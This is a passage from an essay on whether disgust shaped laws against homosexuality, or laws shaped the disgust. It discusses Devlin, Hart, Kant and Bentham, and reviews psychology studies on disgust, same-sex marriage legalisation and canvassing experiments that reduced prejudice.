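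Devlin would identify a society's morality by asking what twelve randomly chosen jurors would agree on after discussion. They wouldn't have to give reasons, and their judgment might be "largely a matter of feeling". He thought disgust was "a good indication that the bounds of toleration are being reached".

Devlin's position is more careful than it may sound. He thought it wasn't enough that most people dislike a practice, and that it would be wrong to punish people out of disgust alone. The disgust has to be "deeply felt and not manufactured", and society has to judge deliberately that the practice is injurious. He wanted the law to respect privacy where possible and to be slow to act on new moral questions. He warned that the indignation behind a law may fade within a generation, but the law can outlast it because it is hard to repeal without seeming to approve of what it forbids.

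But the limits fail where they matter most. Devlin tells people to ask themselves, "calmly and dispassionately", whether they find homosexuality so vile that they can't bear it to exist. If a society really feels this way, he thinks nobody can deny it the right to stamp homosexuality out. People have to be calm when they examine this violent feeling, but they don't have to show that anyone has been injured.

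Devlin's best example is cruelty to animals. Nearly everyone finds it disgusting, and nobody thinks it should be a matter of private choice. According to Sverdlik, Bentham also wanted to make it a crime, but partly because the animals suffer. A legislator who adopted Bentham's reason could ban cruelty to animals even if nobody found it disgusting, and would have no reason to ban sex between willing adults even if everyone found that disgusting.

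The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied on BBC radio on 14 July 1959, in a talk called "Immorality and Treason". He objected to comparing immorality with treason, which has a public aim and public consequences. Lee suggests Hart had a personal reason for his anger. During the war Hart had known Alan Turing, the codebreaker whom a British court later convicted for his homosexuality.

Lee also quotes Hart's test for legislators. Before using the law to enforce popular morality, they should ask whether that morality is based on "ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding", whether people wrongly think that offenders are dangerous in other ways, and whether people understand the blackmail and misery that punishment causes. Hart wanted legislators to find out which beliefs caused the public's disgust, not to ignore it.

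In later lectures Hart distinguished a society's "positive morality", which its members accept, from "critical morality", the principles that anyone can use to judge it. He argued that if a society existed mainly to persecute a minority, it might be better for it to fall apart. Devlin's argument excludes this possibility because it treats a society's survival as reason enough to enforce its morality.

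In 1967 Parliament legalised sex between men in private in England and Wales, with several restrictions, and society did not disintegrate. Devlin could say that public tolerance had already grown by then, so the law was no longer protecting a shared morality. But if he can always say that, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against him. *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)* (Lacey, 2023) describes a recent revival of his general view.

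### Did Kant's principle condemn same-sex acts?

Kant distrusted feeling as a basis for morality and wanted to derive duties from reason. Yet he condemned same-sex acts as fiercely as the people Bentham was criticising, and in his lectures called them "unmentionable". Either reason supports the condemnation, or something other than reason influenced his argument.

In *Kant, Political Liberalism, and the Ethics of Same-Sex Relations*, Schaff finds two arguments in Kant. The first is that nature gave people sexual desire to preserve the species, and same-sex acts can't serve that purpose. The second comes from Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Kant thought people who have sex turn themselves into things for each other's enjoyment. He thought marriage solves this problem because husband and wife each acquire the other, so each gets back what they gave away.

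The second argument rules out all sex outside marriage, not just sex between same-sex couples. It also gives no reason why two men couldn't acquire each other in the same way. Kant simply defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman, so he needs the argument from nature to exclude them. But he didn't apply that argument consistently. He allowed a man and a woman to marry without intending to have children, and he himself never married, although staying single doesn't help continue the species either. Schaff concludes that nothing in Kant's moral theory justifies the condemnation.

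Some scholars think it fits Kant's philosophy better than this suggests. Brecher, in *Animal Desire and Rational Nature*, argues that both of Kant's worries come from his account of sexual desire, so readers can't keep one and discard the other. *Sobre uma suposta incoerência* ("On a supposed inconsistency") argues that Kant's idea of autonomy itself depends on natural purposes, including the purpose of the sexual instinct. Both may well be right about what Kant believed, but a modern reader who doesn't think instincts have purposes that people must respect still has no reason to accept his conclusion.

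Soble (2003), in *Kant and Sexual Perversion*, thinks Kant's condemnation of "unnatural" sex owed much to his feelings. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that the mere thought of such sex stirs up so much aversion that people consider it indecent to name it. He then admits that "it is not easy to produce a rational proof" that it is wrong. Kant is talking about masturbation here, but Soble notes that his lectures condemn homosexuality just as strongly. Kant seems to have been sure of his conclusion before he had an argument for it, as one would expect if it came from aversion.

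We would also expect this if he had learned the conclusion as a child. Schaff blames Kant's religious and historical background, meaning the rules he grew up with. We can't tell from Kant's writings whether he felt the aversion first or was taught it. But they do show that a strict method gives little protection against prejudice, since a philosopher can adopt a prejudice as a premise about nature and then reason carefully from it.

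### Does disgust make people disapprove?

Psychologists can test part of what Bentham claimed. Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *Disgust sensitivity predicts intuitive disapproval of gays*, measured how easily American students were disgusted. The students then read about the director of a music video that had the side effect of encouraging gay men to kiss in public. Earlier research had found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad. The more easily disgusted students were more likely to say the director had encouraged the kissing intentionally, although most of the students denied that encouraging it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when the video encouraged heterosexual couples to kiss. In a second study, easily disgusted students were quicker to associate gay people with bad things.

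Both studies were small, but van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,200 heterosexual adults for *Disgust sensitivity relates to attitudes toward gay men and lesbian women across 31 nations* and found a similar pattern. People who were more disgusted by things that spread disease, such as mould or open sores, had slightly more negative attitudes toward gay men and lesbian women. They also disliked other groups who break traditional sexual norms, such as prostitutes, so the relation wasn't specific to gay people.

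These are correlations, and a strict upbringing could make someone both squeamish and disapproving. To show that disgust causes disapproval, experimenters have to induce disgust. They have done this with foul smells, bitter drinks and unpleasant films, then asked participants to judge unrelated acts.

Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 of these studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* Disgusted participants judged more harshly by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. The effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' preference for positive results. Smells and tastes had seemed to work better than other ways of inducing disgust, but in 2020 eleven research teams repeated a well-known experiment with a bitter drink on 1,137 people and found no reliable effect.

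The popular claim that a bad smell makes people moralistic is probably wrong, or the effect is trivially small. But Bentham and Devlin were writing about disgust at the act itself, whose effect on moral judgment is much harder to test. An experimenter can't easily make people disgusted by gay sex without also telling them something about it, and people who already think an act is wrong may call it disgusting for that reason.

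### Which manners survived

In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols studied whether disgust affects which rules survive over centuries. He used the rules in a guide to manners that Erasmus wrote for boys in 1530. Some forbid things that most people find revolting, such as wiping one's nose on one's clothes. Others are arbitrary, such as the rule that a guest should put his napkin over his left shoulder or left forearm. Coders judged which acts were likely to cause disgust and which rules people still follow. The rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived.

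Nichols concludes that people invent rules for many reasons, then keep and pass on the ones that fit what they already feel. If so, disgust could help preserve a law against homosexuality even if lawmakers passed it for another reason, such as fear of God's anger.

In another paper from 2002, *Norms with Feeling*, Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, which people usually say about harming someone but not about bad table manners. Participants who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide. Disgust therefore seems to make a rule feel as though no authority could change it. That may be part of what people mean when they call an act "unnatural".

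The etiquette study's weakness is that its coders grew up with the rules that survived. The sociologist Norbert Elias, who studied the same kinds of books, argued that centuries of training in manners made Europeans more easily disgusted. Perhaps the sight of someone wiping his nose on his sleeve revolts modern readers partly because Erasmus's rule against it survived. Nichols can answer that people nearly everywhere are disgusted by mucus and other bodily substances. That answer is much less plausible for disgust at sex between men, since Greek writers, as Bentham noted, mentioned such sex without embarrassment.

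The filter must also be fairly weak, because many countries have repealed their laws against homosexuality while plenty of their citizens still felt disgust.

### Did legalising same-sex marriage change what people felt?

If rules can create hostile feelings, friendlier rules should reduce them. Researchers had a good opportunity to test this in June 2015, when the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

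*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports an experiment run before the ruling. Participants who read that the court was likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage supported it more, and thought other Americans supported it more, than those who read that such a ruling was unlikely. The researchers also surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the ruling. After it, people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes hadn't changed.

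Ofosu and colleagues (2019) got a different result in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*. They used about a million responses from visitors to a research website over 12 years. Some states legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court did, each at its own time. Bias against gay people was already falling in those states, but it fell roughly twice as fast after legalisation. In the states that never legalised it themselves, bias rose after the court imposed it.

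The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tankard and Paluck followed people for a short time, and feelings may take longer to change than beliefs about what other people think. An unchanged national average could also hide a fall in some states and a rise in others. But Ofosu and colleagues can't rule out that states legalised same-sex marriage because opinion there was already shifting quickly. Their data also come from volunteers on a website, and the kind of person who visits it may change from year to year.

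European evidence gives some support to the idea that laws change attitudes. In *Do laws shape attitudes?*, Aksoy and colleagues (2020) compared countries that recognised same-sex relationships at different times. Attitudes to gay people improved after recognition but not before it, and views on other social issues didn't shift at the same time. This makes it less likely that the countries were just becoming more liberal, although a campaign for the new law could have had much the same effect as the law itself.

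The rise in bias where the court overruled the states is the most useful finding for this debate, if it is real. A law may change feelings mainly when people take it as a sign of what their own community thinks, and may only make them angrier when they think outsiders have forced it on them.

### Ten minutes at the door

Laws can change attitudes toward gay people without anyone meeting a gay person. Defenders of sympathy hope that hearing about someone's life will change attitudes more. In 2014 a paper in *Science* reported that a single conversation with a gay canvasser had lasting effects on voters' support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it the next year, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found strong evidence that the data were fake.

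Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In Miami, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters. They talked with some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and with the rest about recycling. Canvassers asked voters in the first group about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect that experience with what transgender people go through.

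On a scale from 0 to 100, this made voters' feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer than those of the recycling group. The change lasted at least three months and was larger than the average improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. The voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing the arguments against it. Canvassers who weren't transgender were effective too.

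Later effects were much smaller. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three experiments on attitudes toward either transgender people or immigrants living in the country illegally, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in total. In the first, on immigrants, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged stories without judging each other, prejudice fell by 0.08 standard deviations and stayed lower for at least four months. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 53rd percentile.

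In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman also tried to find out which part of the conversation mattered. Hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group consistently reduced prejudice, and asking voters to think of a similar experience of their own added little. So people may only need to listen to what a stranger has been through, without imagining themselves in the stranger's place as Smith recommended.

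None of these later experiments was about gay people, and all of them included only voters willing to answer a survey and open the door. They still show that hearing about other people's lives can reduce a prejudice when argument alone doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with the view that feeling only distorts judgment. But a canvasser with a moving story about a crime victim might also make voters more hostile to immigrants, which these experiments didn't test.

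### Which came first

Feelings and rules probably strengthen each other, but the evidence for each direction differs in kind. The idea that disgust produced the original laws is plausible, but it rests on what legislators wrote and on arguments like Bentham's, and no experiment can separate a medieval legislator's disgust from his fear of God. Researchers can observe recent changes directly, and these suggest that laws affect what people think their neighbours believe and sometimes what they feel themselves.

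Whether the feelings or the rules came first can also differ from place to place. In India, the British drafters' revulsion may well have come before section 377, but Indians' own feelings can't have produced a law they had no say in. Former British colonies haven't been clearly slower than other countries to repeal such laws, so living under them doesn't seem to have made people's disgust especially persistent.

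A criminal law can also protect a prejudice it didn't create. The canvassing experiments suggest that people become less hostile when they hear about the lives of people in another group. Where homosexuality is a crime, a gay man risks prison by talking about his life, so his neighbours may never hear about it from him. Their disgust can then persist, and legislators can cite it as a reason to keep the law. Nobody has tested this whole sequence, but if it is right, telling people in such a country to trust their sympathy won't help much until gay people can safely talk to them about their lives.
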